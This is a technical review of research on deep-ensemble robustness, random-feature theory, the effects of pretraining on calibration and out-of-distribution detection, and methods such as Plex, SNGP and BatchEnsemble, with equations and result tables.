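Models that do better on ordinary test data usually do better on shifted data too, and for many image benchmarks the relation is close to a straight line. A model has effective robustness if it does better out of distribution than this line predicts. With $\beta$ as the line fitted to ordinary single models, the effective robustness of a model $f$ is

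$$\text{acc}_{\text{out}}(f) - \beta\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{in}}(f)\bigr).$$

An ensemble that moves up the line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy under shift has improved under shift only as much as any model with the same in-distribution accuracy would have. An ensemble with effective robustness would be above the line.

Abe and colleagues found almost the same linear relationship between in-distribution error on ImageNet and out-of-distribution error on ImageNetV2 for 93 single models and 274 ensembles. In each group, in-distribution error explained over 99% of the variation in out-of-distribution error. Results were similar for log loss and the Brier score, with at least 98% of the variation explained in each group. The fits were looser on CIFAR-10. The paper prints identical fit statistics for CINIC-10 and CIFAR-10.1, so one set is probably a misprint. Under the strongest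 artificial corruptions, the single models' results did not follow a clear line, but they still overlapped heavily with those of the ensembles.

The evidence on calibration is much weaker. A model's ECE on ordinary data barely predicts its ECE on shifted data, which leaves no line to measure against. Abe and colleagues therefore used a related measure that squares the gap in each bin before averaging:

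$$\text{rESCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b)^2}$$

On CIFAR-10 this gave a usable trend, and the ensembles followed it. On ImageNet the models fell into two groups, and a straight line explained only about 10% of the variation. Because the line predicts so poorly, the ensembles' failure to beat it is weak evidence that they add no robustness. With ordinary ECE, the ensembles showed some effective robustness on CIFAR-10.1, but not on the other two natural shifts. This gap in the evidence matters because calibration under shift was a large part of the 2019 case for ensembles.

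Abe and colleagues tested ensembles that mix architectures, since networks with the same architecture may be too alike. They sorted their collected models into groups of similar accuracy and built each ensemble from four models drawn at random within a group. These ensembles were more diverse, but their effective robustness was no higher.

The same was true of implicit ensembles, which produce several predictions from one network. The tests covered Monte Carlo dropout and MIMO, which trains several subnetworks inside one network, but included only 18 implicit ensembles. The paper also names BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* later found that it behaves more like a single network than a true ensemble, so its position on the line would reveal little about ensembles.

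### Why theory predicts the match

The experiments can't explain why a larger network should resemble an ensemble. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved it for a simplified model of a neural network, the random-feature model:

$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}} \sum_{i=1}^{D} \theta_i\, \phi(\omega_i, x)$$

Each $\phi(\omega_i, x)$ is a feature of the input with randomly chosen parameters $\omega_i$, and $D$ is the number of features, or the width. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta_i$, like training only the last layer of a randomly initialised network. The model is overparameterised if it has more features than training examples. It can then fit every training label exactly, and training finds the exact fit with the smallest weights.

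As the width grows without limit, the random choices average out and the model approaches a fixed function $h_\infty$. Dern and colleagues proved that averaging infinitely many models of finite width gives the same function, provided each is overparameterised. Each finite model is therefore $h_\infty$ plus a random deviation that averages to zero, and its expected squared error at an input with true value $f(x)$ is

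$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x) - f(x))^2\bigr] = \bigl(h_\infty(x) - f(x)\bigr)^2 + \text{Var}[h(x)].$$

Averaging $M$ models doesn't change the first term and divides the second by $M$. Making one model $M$ times as wide has roughly the same effect, because the variance is about inversely proportional to the width. So $M$ models with $D$ features each should have about the same error as one model with $MD$ features. The argument applies at each input separately, whether or not that input comes from the training distribution.

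The theory also gives disagreement a precise meaning. Since the models' average is $h_\infty$,

$$\text{Var}[h(x)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(h(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\bigr].$$

The variance between members is the average squared change in a member's prediction from making that member infinitely wide. This is close to what Abe and colleagues inferred from their correlations. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, the variance is also proportional to the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, so the Bayesian interpretation holds. In simulations with ReLU features, which are closer to those of real networks, the two variances differed substantially.

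This is consistent with older ensemble methods, which mostly combine models too small to fit their training data exactly. Averaging such models has a regularising effect that changes the function they approach, so intuitions from those methods may not carry over to modern networks.

Dern and colleagues' result is exact only without a ridge penalty, which discourages large weights. They showed that, for a small penalty, the gap between the ensemble and the single larger model grows at most in proportion to the penalty. Their experiments were also small, using three-layer neural networks trained on 12,000 examples to predict house prices. Ensembles and single networks with equal numbers of weights had about the same error, but the test data came from the same dataset as the training data.

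### When the single model does better

Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024) reached a stronger conclusion about the same kind of model in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*. They divided a fixed number of features equally among the members and tuned the ridge penalty for each ensemble size. Under their assumptions, which include approximately Gaussian features, the expected error can only rise as the number of members grows, so a single model with all the features is always the best choice.

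Adding members to an ensemble reduces only the variance, and a larger model reduces it faster if one adjusts the penalty to keep the systematic error constant. Splitting the budget among several members worsens performance very little when each has many more features than there are training examples, which agrees with Dern and colleagues. The difference becomes noticeable when each member has about as many features as there are examples, or fewer.

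But the theorem assumes a well-tuned regularisation penalty. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, ensembles came close to the best error over a wider range of penalties than a single model did. An ensemble may therefore be the safer choice for someone who can't tune the penalty carefully.

All of this theory assumes frozen features, but real networks learn theirs. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) trained image and language networks of different widths. Narrow networks did worse partly because of variance between random seeds, which averaging removes, but much more because of a systematic error that remains even in a large ensemble. A single wide network beat ensembles of narrower ones, by a larger margin on harder tasks such as ImageNet and language modelling. At large widths, neither averaging nor extra width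 made much difference.

These results came from training with little or no repetition of the data. When Vyas and colleagues trained repeatedly on 50,000 images with half the labels corrupted, some ensembles of narrow networks beat ensembles of wider ones. This shows that greater width isn't always better, but not that an ensemble would beat one wide network. Ordinary classifiers also see their training images many times, so the exception could matter in practice. The study didn't test distribution shift.

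### Reconciling the result with the 2019 check

Ovadia and colleagues doubled a network's width and still did not match an ensemble. This is compatible with the 2022 result, because Abe and colleagues used a much wider network that already matched the ensemble's performance, and they tested it on natural shifts instead of corrupted images. Together the two findings suggest that some larger network can often match an ensemble, but that making a given network somewhat wider may not be enough.

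That is a serious restriction for anyone choosing a method. Abe and colleagues acknowledge that ensembling is a reliable way to improve a network and that training one network to match an ensemble isn't always straightforward. Someone with a working classifier can train four more copies in parallel without redesigning anything. A larger network may need a new architecture, new training settings and more memory on each machine, and its calibration still has to be checked.

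Many recent comparisons don't test Abe and colleagues' claim. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, for example, the ensembles beat a network the size of one member, which Abe and colleagues would also expect. Testing their claim also requires a larger single network, preferably one that has as many weights as the ensemble or uses as much computation.

Their evidence comes from image classifiers and concerns model size, not pretraining. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) points out that people now commonly download a large pretrained model and fine-tune it, and that training or running several such models can be prohibitively expensive. Copies fine-tuned from the same starting point also tend to end up in the same low-loss region, which limits their diversity. An ensemble of large pretrained models is therefore more expensive and may help less, but a team already using the largest model it can afford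 can't switch to a larger one either.

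## What does pretraining itself add under shift?

The effects of size and pretraining are hard to separate because the largest networks are usually also pretrained on the most data. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) isolated the effect of pretraining in image classifiers by using the same architecture and changing only the initial weights. They found that pretraining greatly improved calibration. But they measured calibration on test data without distribution shift, so the case for pretraining under shift depends mostly on other evidence.

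### The same network with and without pretraining

The paper responded to He, Girshick and Dollár, who had claimed a year earlier that pretraining on ImageNet only speeds up training. In their experiments on finding objects in photographs, networks trained from scratch caught up with pretrained ones given enough training, even with a tenth of the data. Hendrycks and colleagues accepted this for accuracy on ordinary data but argued that pretraining improves a network in ways that accuracy doesn't measure.

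The experiments used the same 40-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (small images in 200 classes). One version trained from scratch for 100 passes through the task's data. The other trained first on downsized ImageNet photographs and then for 10 passes on the task's data (20 for Tiny ImageNet). Both versions have the same number of weights, so model size can't explain a difference between them.

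| Task | Calibration error, from scratch | Calibration error, pretrained | Detection AUROC, from scratch | Detection AUROC, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9% | 1.2% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.3% | 2.5% | 69.4% | 83.1% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 7.0% | 2.9% | 71.8% | 73.9% |

The calibration error here is ECE with bins that adapt to the data. The other two columns concern detection of out-of-distribution inputs such as textures, random noise and photographs of scenes. Each input gets an outlier score $s(x)$, in this case the negative of the network's confidence. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that an out-of-distribution input scores higher than an in-distribution one:

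$$\text{AUROC} = P\bigl(s(x_{\text{out}}) > s(x_{\text{in}})\bigr)$$

An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network can have a high AUROC and still be badly overconfident.

The calibration gains are less impressive than they look. They were measured on networks without temperature scaling, and Guo and colleagues' results suggest that temperature scaling, a much simpler correction, may do as well on in-distribution data. The two versions also differed in more than their starting weights, since only the one trained from scratch used dropout.

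A test on adversarial images, whose pixels an attacker changes slightly to cause errors, comes closer to shift. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a wider network on such images, with and without pretraining that also used adversarial images. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was about the same, at 87.1% with pretraining and 87.3% without, but accuracy on attacked images was 57.4% with pretraining and 45.8% without. Pretraining therefore improved robustness without improving ordinary accuracy. However, a deliberate attack is unlike most shifts a deployed model meets, and the result concerns accuracy rather than confidence.

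### Text from a different source

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, tested more natural shifts. They built pairs of training and test sets from seven text datasets. In one pair, models trained on long film reviews by ordinary viewers and were tested on short ones by critics. They compared pretrained transformers, the design behind current language models, with older designs such as word counts, convolutional networks and recurrent networks. The transformers included BERT, the best known, and RoBERTa, a version of BERT pretrained on more text.

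When trained on the long reviews, a convolutional network and the smaller BERT were almost equally accurate in-distribution, at 91.0% and 91.8%. On the short reviews they scored 83.0% and 87.6%, so BERT lost about half as much. A recurrent network fell from 89.9% to 63.7%. BERT did not have this advantage over the convolutional network when they were trained on short reviews and tested on long ones, where each lost 4.4 points.

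The differences were larger when the task was to rate how similar two sentences are. The ratings from a recurrent network trained on news headlines had a correlation of 0.66 with human ratings on other headlines, but −0.02 on sentence pairs from a different news dataset. RoBERTa's correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.76.

To test detection, the researchers trained classifiers on the short film reviews and gave them text from five unrelated datasets. With each classifier's threshold set to catch 95% of the unrelated text, a recurrent network wrongly flagged an average of 92% of ordinary reviews, the best older model 63%, and the larger BERT 31%. Some older models were more confident on the unrelated text than on film reviews.

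The study gives some evidence that the benefit doesn't come from model size. Larger versions of BERT lost at least as much accuracy under shift as smaller ones, while RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more data, did better than the larger BERT. However, RoBERTa's false-alarm rate was worse, at 43%.

The comparison with older models is harder to interpret because the study had no transformer trained from scratch, so pretraining, architecture and size all changed together. The older networks also used word representations learned from large amounts of text. One set, GloVe, was learned from about 840 billion tokens, compared with about 3 billion for BERT, so the quantity of data can't be the whole explanation. The study did not report ECE, so its results concern accuracy and detection rather than calibration.

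Pretraining may also fail to help when the data are noisy. *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* (Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral, 2022) compared ten text models and found that the pretrained transformers were less robust to noise than the older designs.

### Detecting classes that the task left out

The hardest detection tests use new classes that resemble the known ones. A CIFAR-100 classifier can easily detect that a house number is outside its classes, but CIFAR-10 is harder because its cars and trucks resemble CIFAR-100's buses and pickup trucks. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised the best AUROC on this pair from about 85% to 96% by fine-tuning a Vision Transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which has about 21,000 classes.

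Their best outlier score used the network's internal features instead of its confidence. Let $f(x)$ be the features that the last layer receives. One computes the mean $\mu_c$ of these features for each training class $c$, and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to the nearest class, adjusted for how much the features normally vary in each direction:

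$$s(x) = \min_c \,(f(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (f(x) - \mu_c)$$

An image far from every class gets a high score, even if the classifier assigns it to one of them with confidence.

Comparisons between pretrained models show that the increase from 85% to 96% reflects more than pretraining. All the models below were pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100.

| Model | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, confidence |
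|---|---|---|---|
| Small residual network | 87.0% | 81.7% | 81.2% |
| Large residual network | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.7% |
| MLP-Mixer (neither convolutional nor a transformer) | 90.4% | 95.3% | 90.2% |
| Vision Transformer | 91.0% | 95.5% | 91.9% |
| Vision Transformer, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| Vision Transformer, pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 88.8% | 81.3% |

The small residual network did worse than the earlier record despite its pretraining. The large one detected new classes less well than the Vision Transformer, even though it was slightly more accurate and has over four times as many weights. Architecture evidently matters a great deal. So do labels in pretraining, since the model pretrained without them did worse than an equally accurate one pretrained with them.

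A second test used the bacterial DNA task on which ensembles had been badly overconfident in 2019. Fort and colleagues pretrained a transformer to fill in hidden letters of DNA sequences, then fine-tuned it on the ten known classes. Its AUROC was 77%, versus 65% for a convolutional network without pretraining. Here too, the two models differed in architecture as well as pretraining.

### Why pretraining might help

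A network trained on a small dataset can learn features that act as shortcuts, predicting the label in that dataset but not elsewhere. Fort and colleagues suggest that broad pretraining makes this less likely. The adversarial experiment from 2019 gives some support. Hendrycks and colleagues froze the pretrained features, trained only the last layer and still classified 46.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, slightly more than the 45.8% from training the whole network from scratch. Much of the robustness must therefore have been in the pretrained features already.

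Pretraining also helps by reducing overfitting. Long training tends to make a network overconfident, and a pretrained network needs only a few passes through the task's data, so it has less time to become overconfident. Hendrycks and colleagues found a similar benefit when they replaced some of the training labels with wrong ones. Networks trained from scratch eventually memorised the wrong labels, and pretraining reduced test error on CIFAR-10, averaged over all levels of label noise, from 28.7% to 15.9%.

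If pretraining improves calibration mainly by reducing overfitting, the benefit should shrink when the task has plenty of data of its own. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found something close to this in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They pretrained residual networks on three datasets, ranging from ImageNet itself (1.3 million images, so no outside data) to a set of 300 million images, then fine-tuned and tested them on ImageNet. More pretraining data raised accuracy, but after temperature scaling the ECE of a small network barely changed (0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 for the three sets). Pretraining for longer made networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated. These results are in-distribution, so they don't show whether the extra data would help calibration under shift.

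The simplest way pretraining could help under shift is by already covering the inputs that are meant to be new in the test. This would make the model more reliable in practice, but the test would no longer measure how well it handles unfamiliar inputs.

### Do these tests measure shift at all?

Distribution shift is relative to a model's training data, which for a fine-tuned model includes the pretraining set. A photograph of a truck is out-of-distribution for a fine-tuning set without trucks, but it may not be for the millions of images used in pretraining.

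In the CIFAR test, the overlap is probably large. Hendrycks and colleagues counted 153 classes related to CIFAR-10 among standard ImageNet's 1,000, and ImageNet-21k has many more classes. Fort and colleagues themselves likened the familiarity a model gains from broad pretraining to a person's familiarity with cats and trucks.

Their experiment used CLIP, a model pretrained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, which can classify an image by matching it to a list of class names. Given only the names of the CIFAR-100 classes, CLIP detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 69%. Adding the names of the ten CIFAR-10 classes raised the figure to 95%, without any training on either dataset. CLIP could already recognize the supposedly unknown classes from its pretraining.

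Class overlap doesn't explain all of the gains from pretraining. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 related classes from pretraining, adversarial accuracy fell by only about one percentage point. For Tiny ImageNet, they removed all 200 of its classes, and pretraining still reduced calibration error from 7.0% to 2.9%. Pretraining on photographs of scenes also improved calibration on CIFAR-10 almost as much as pretraining on ImageNet did. But the detection gain on Tiny ImageNet was only 2 points, compared with 14 on CIFAR-100, where the overlapping classes stayed in. This is consistent with overlap mattering more for detection than for calibration, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

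The DNA test separates its data more cleanly, because its test classes are bacteria discovered after 2016 and its other data are older. But Fort and colleagues added the unlabelled validation data to the pretraining set, and those data include 60 bacterial classes outside the ten known ones. The pretrained model had therefore seen more kinds of bacteria than the network it was compared with, though not the test classes.

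Overlap between the pretraining data and the test data complicates the comparison with ensembles. The ensembles in the 2019 benchmark were trained only on the task's own data, so the unfamiliar classes were new to them. If a pretrained model beats them on the same test, part of its advantage may come from earlier training on such images, which is weak evidence of how either would behave on something new to both. This distinction matters a lot for someone with a rare sensor or an unusual patient population, though it may not for someone whose inputs resemble ordinary web photographs.

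### Satellite images under cloud

Satellite images are a useful test because one can choose models whose pretraining data closely match the task. *Beyond Accuracy* compared eight models pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on ordinary photographs. The researchers froze every model and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images of four classification datasets, at five levels of severity.

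On clean images the two groups were equivalent. The satellite models averaged 84.7% accuracy and an ECE of 0.034, and the others 83.9% and 0.038. Under the middle grade of cloud, average accuracy across all models fell to 34%. The satellite models had an ECE of 0.400, compared with 0.241 for the others, and were worse calibrated for every type and grade of corruption. They were also no more accurate under shift.

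The lack of cloudy images in many satellite pretraining sets probably isn't the full explanation, because the gap also appeared under blur and noise. Another possibility is that ordinary image models are often pretrained on artificially blurred and recoloured pictures, which cover the corruptions better even though their subject matter is further away. The groups also differed in architecture and size, so the gap can't be attributed to the pretraining data alone.

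The study's explanation is that a model's features can be too stable. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, the features of corrupted images scored about 0.82 against those of the clean originals for the satellite models, and about 0.61 for the others. Yet the satellite models' accuracy fell just as far. If the features hardly change when an image becomes unreadable, the classifier that uses them will tend to stay just as confident. The evidence is a correlation across 15 models, with at least one exception. The satellite model Panopticon had stable features but was the least overconfident of all.

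The usual remedies did little. Under the middle grade of cloud, temperature scaling barely changed the satellite models' average ECE and raised the other group's slightly, to 0.251. Ensembles helped somewhat at that grade, but for Prithvi, one of the satellite models, a small improvement became a small deterioration by the highest grade. However, these "deep ensembles" were five linear classifiers on the same frozen features, so their members could not disagree about anything the features had lost. The result therefore doesn't show how an ensemble of separately fine-tuned models would perform.

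Replacing the linear classifier with a Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under severe cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from about 0.036 to 0.108. Variational inference showed a similar pattern on handwritten digits in 2019. This trade-off is worthwhile only for users who expect severe shift.

The study mainly compares choices of pretraining data, so it offers less evidence about pretraining in general. Its only model without pretraining used random filters, and its ECE was about the same as the others' on clean images (0.039) but the highest under the heaviest cloud (0.82). Learned features were therefore better than random ones, even where satellite pretraining was no better than ordinary pretraining. The study also kept its models frozen, and fine-tuning the whole network might change how its confidence responds to cloud.

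Roschewitz and colleagues did fine-tune whole networks and also trained some from scratch, so their comparison is more direct evidence that pretraining helps. The satellite results are compatible with that evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that a pretrained model's confidence will stay reliable under an untested shift, even when its pretraining data seem to match the task closely.

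## Do reliability methods still help when added to a large pretrained model?

Pretraining tends to improve calibration, but pretrained models can still be badly overconfident under shift. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022), the largest direct test of its time, added ensemble and Bayesian methods to large pretrained models. The additions improved calibration and many other scores, but on most tasks a larger model or more pretraining data made a bigger difference. Researchers have since questioned whether BatchEnsemble, one of the main additions, behaves like an ensemble at all.

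Tran and colleagues built Plex (short for "pretrained large model extensions") on two existing designs, the Vision Transformer for images and T5 for text, each in three sizes (Small, Base and Large). The vision models have about 22 to 325 million weights and the text models 77 to 880 million. They pretrained the vision models on ImageNet-21k or on JFT, Google's own collection of web images, and started the text models from existing T5 weights. Several of the researchers had helped invent the methods they tested.

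### The benchmark

The suite has ten types of task in three areas.

| Area | Task | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Calibration | Does confidence match accuracy? |
| Uncertainty | Selective prediction | How good are the results if the model can hand over or reject its least certain cases? |
| Uncertainty | Open set recognition | Can the model detect inputs from classes that were not in its training data? |
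| Uncertainty | Label uncertainty | Do the probabilities match the spread of labels from human raters? |
| Robust generalisation | In-distribution generalisation | How good are the predictions on ordinary test data? |
| Robust generalisation | Covariate shift | How good are they when the inputs change but the classes don't? |
| Robust generalisation | Subpopulation shift | How good are they on rare or unseen subgroups? |
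| Adaptation | Few-shot learning | How much can the model learn from 1 to 25 examples per class? |
| Adaptation | Few-shot uncertainty | Are its calibration and detection still good after so few examples? |
| Adaptation | Active learning | Can it choose which examples are worth labelling? |

These tasks use 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for testing under shift. The images range from CIFAR and ImageNet photographs to retinal scans and slides of tumour tissue. The three language tasks are deciding whether one sentence follows from another, detecting toxic comments, and matching a chatbot request to one of about 260 intents. For the toxicity task, the training data come from Wikipedia discussion pages and the shifted data are comments from news sites.

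The tests mostly use the model's ordinary output probabilities, without task-specific scores or adjustments. This makes the suite a fair test of a general-purpose model, but a team that needs one particular ability would normally tune for it.

### What the average score hides

Tran and colleagues summarise each model with a reliability score. They convert every metric to a scale from 0 to 100, with higher values better, and take the plain average of 139 metrics for vision or 54 for language:

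$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j$$

Accuracy needs no conversion, and an ECE of 2% becomes 98. A log loss of zero becomes 100, and a log loss of $\log K$, which a predictor gets by giving all $K$ classes equal probability, becomes 0. A confidently wrong model can have a higher loss, so $\log K$ isn't a true upper limit.

This average gives calibration very little weight and adaptation a lot. Halving an ECE of 2% raises one metric from 98 to 99, which adds less than 0.01 to the average of 139 metrics. The published overall and area scores for four vision models are consistent with adaptation metrics making up roughly 80% of the total.

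The overall score can therefore rise even when two of the three areas decline. This happened with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each part of an image to only some of its subnetworks. Its overall score was 86.76, compared with 85.99 for the plain model, because its adaptation score rose from 84.65 to 85.75. Its uncertainty score was lower (91.97 against 92.71), as was its prediction score (90.52 against 91.13).

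### BatchEnsemble

A deep ensemble stores a full set of weights for every member. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, proposed storing one shared set and giving each member a cheap way to modify it. Take a layer with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, and let $W$ be its shared weight matrix. Member $i$ has two vectors of its own, $r_i$ with $m$ entries and $s_i$ with $n$, and its weights are

$$W_i = W \circ r_i s_i^\top,$$

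where $\circ$ means multiplying entry by entry. The weight from input $a$ to output $b$ is thus $W_{ab}$ times the member's factor for input $a$ and its factor for output $b$. The matrix $r_i s_i^\top$ has rank one, because every row is a multiple of the same vector. A member can strengthen or weaken whole inputs and outputs, but it can't change a single connection independently of the others.

No one needs to build the separate matrices. At each layer, the computation is:

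1. Take one copy of the input per member and multiply each copy by that member's $r_i$.
2. Multiply all the copies by the shared matrix $W$ in a single batch.
3. Multiply each result by that member's $s_i$ and apply the layer's usual nonlinear function.

BatchEnsemble averages its members' probabilities after the last layer, as in any ensemble. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four separate members need 4 million weights, while BatchEnsemble needs 1 million shared weights plus 2,000 per member. Wen and colleagues report that four members add 10% to the number of weights in a 32-layer image network, whereas four separate networks would add 300%.

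BatchEnsemble's saving in computation is less certain, because the hardware still processes a copy of the input for each member. In one test in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, training took 15 minutes for one network, 75 minutes for four separate networks and 61 minutes for a four-member BatchEnsemble in which every member saw all the data. Tran and colleagues kept the extra computation low by using BatchEnsemble only in the network's last two blocks.

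### The Gaussian-process last layer

An ordinary classifier can be very confident about an input unlike anything in its training data if the input is far from a boundary between classes. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) proposed making uncertainty depend on distance from the training data instead. Its example is a weather chatbot, which has to detect questions about other topics.

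The method, called SNGP, replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. Let $h(x)$ be the features that the last layer receives. SNGP transforms them using random numbers $A$ and $c$ that stay fixed, then computes a vector of logits $z$ and a variance $v$:

$$\phi(x) = \cos(A\,h(x) + c), \qquad z(x) = \phi(x)^\top \beta, \qquad v(x) = \phi(x)^\top (I + \Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1} \phi(x)$$

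Training adjusts $\beta$. The matrix $\Phi^\top\Phi$ is the sum of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the training examples, so it shows which directions in feature space the training data cover. If there were only one transformed feature and it equalled 1 for all $n$ training examples, a test input with the same value would have a variance of $1/(1+n)$, which is 0.5 after one example and 0.01 after 99. With many features, an input keeps its full variance if its features point in a direction that the training data never covered.

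The last step shrinks the logits according to the variance, which works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. An input far from the training data gets flatter probabilities even if its original logits were extreme.

This only works if unfamiliar inputs also have unfamiliar features. SNGP therefore uses spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, to help preserve distances through the network. Tran and colleagues left this step out because they found that pretrained features already reflected how similar inputs were in meaning. That may not hold for every shift. For example, the satellite models discussed earlier produced much the same features for cloudy images as for clear ones.

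SNGP also covers only part of a model's uncertainty. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) points out that SNGP expresses uncertainty about an input's position in feature space but not about the network's weights. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* notes that it also misses the differences between separately trained solutions. Still, the review ranks SNGP among the strongest single-model methods and says it matches deep ensembles on calibration and out-of-distribution detection.

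### The heteroscedastic last layer

Some inputs are ambiguous however much data a model has seen. One photograph may clearly show a truck, while another shows a dog that raters assign to either of two breeds. A heteroscedastic last layer lets the amount of label noise vary between inputs. For each input, it predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ for the logits. The class probabilities are then an average over random draws $u$ from that distribution:

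$$p_k = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu(x),\, \Sigma(x))}\left[\frac{\exp(u_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(u_j/\tau)}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ needs tuning. The covariances let the noise be correlated across classes, so the model can split its probability between two breeds of dog without giving any to trucks. With 1,000 classes, a full covariance matrix has about 500,000 distinct entries for every image, so the method uses a low-rank approximation.

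The heteroscedastic layer models aleatoric uncertainty, while the Gaussian-process layer models part of the epistemic uncertainty. Plex combines BatchEnsemble with the heteroscedastic layer in its vision model and with the Gaussian-process layer in its language model. These combinations ranked best on the benchmark, which gives Plex some advantage when judged by the same benchmark.

### When to add each method

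BatchEnsemble worked best when Tran and colleagues used it in both pretraining and fine-tuning. On ImageNet, this did better on all three reported metrics than using it only during fine-tuning. Deep ensembles also improved more when their members were pretrained separately. An ensemble of four separately pretrained vision models raised the uncertainty score from 92.71 to 93.44, but an ensemble of four models fine-tuned from one pretrained model raised it only to 92.83.

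Adding a last-layer method only during fine-tuning worked about as well as also using it in pretraining. This matters to anyone who downloads a pretrained model, since they can replace its last layer but can't repeat its pretraining. Tran and colleagues had limited compute, so they added all the methods to the language models only during fine-tuning. The text results therefore don't show how well BatchEnsemble would work if it were also used in pretraining.

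### Size and pretraining against the additions

Each step up in model size took about four times the computation, roughly as much as an ensemble of four of the smaller models. The larger single model tended to beat that ensemble, which extends Abe and colleagues' conclusion to pretrained models. Ensembling still improved results at a given size.

Most scores also depended on how well the model had learned its pretraining data. Across the vision models, those with lower training loss on JFT had higher overall reliability scores (correlation −0.98). Even the detection of new classes had a correlation of 0.99 with pretraining performance. Much of the suite therefore seems to measure how good the underlying model is.

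Calibration was the exception, as neither ECE nor the ability to rank correct predictions above wrong ones closely followed pretraining loss. The correlation between JFT training loss and the overall uncertainty score was also weaker, at −0.76. A model with lower pretraining loss is therefore not necessarily better calibrated, so the added methods could still help.

Plex roughly halved the vision models' average expected calibration error (ECE) on ordinary test data, where it was already below 2.5%, and reduced it by about 3% on the six out-of-distribution sets. Two of those sets reuse the original CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images with new human labels, so the out-of-distribution average doesn't purely measure the effect of changed inputs. Tran and colleagues also did not include temperature scaling in their comparison, and it alone might have produced the in-distribution gain.

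For language, Plex's additions mattered more to calibration than model size did. The Base model with Plex had a lower average ECE than the plain Large model, which has more than three times as many weights. Selective prediction results were mixed. The plain Large model scored higher on sentence pairs from new genres (0.983 against 0.973), but the Base Plex model scored higher on rare chatbot requests (0.856 against 0.835). No method clearly improved calibration after few-shot training.

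### Scans unlike the pretraining data

The retinal task is a good test of shift because its images look nothing like ordinary web photographs. Tran and colleagues fine-tuned their models to diagnose diabetic eye disease in patients from the United States, then tested them on scans of patients from India taken with different equipment. They compared these models with the best ensemble of 50-layer networks trained from scratch.

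| Model | Accuracy, US | Log loss, US | Accuracy, India | Log loss, India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained from scratch | 91.6% | 0.25 | 87.6% | 0.92 |
| Plain model pretrained on JFT | 88.7% | 0.30 | 85.5% | 0.49 |
| Plex pretrained on JFT | 90.0% | 0.28 | 88.8% | 0.45 |

The ensemble did best on the American scans but had by far the worst log loss on the Indian ones. On the Indian scans, the plain pretrained model was less accurate than the ensemble but had about half its log loss, so it was confidently wrong much less often. Adding the Plex methods lowered log loss further and raised accuracy above the ensemble's. Most of the improvement in log loss thus came from switching to the pretrained model, while the gain in accuracy required the Plex methods. The pretrained models also had a different architecture and many more weights, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

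Even with Plex, the models' confidence was not fully reliable on the Indian scans. Accuracy should rise as a model rejects the cases it is least certain about, but it began to fall once the models had rejected more than a certain share, because some of their most confident predictions were wrong.

### Does BatchEnsemble behave like an ensemble?

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* compared a four-member BatchEnsemble with the other methods on the small CIFAR-10 networks described earlier. These are the results on the most severe corruptions, with disagreement measured as mutual information.

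| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | ECE | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 55.8% | 2.55 | 0.323 | n/a |
| BatchEnsemble | 54.7% | 2.36 | 0.308 | 0.008 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 57.8% | 2.05 | 0.251 | 0.088 |
| Deep ensemble | 57.5% | 1.68 | 0.206 | 0.176 |

BatchEnsemble was slightly better calibrated but slightly less accurate than the single network. Its members disagreed less than a twentieth as much as the deep ensemble's members did. It was no better than a single network at detecting photographs of house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.888 against 0.893. In another test, on handwritten digits, the members had nearly identical weights and almost always predicted the same class, even when the images were corrupted or showed clothing instead.

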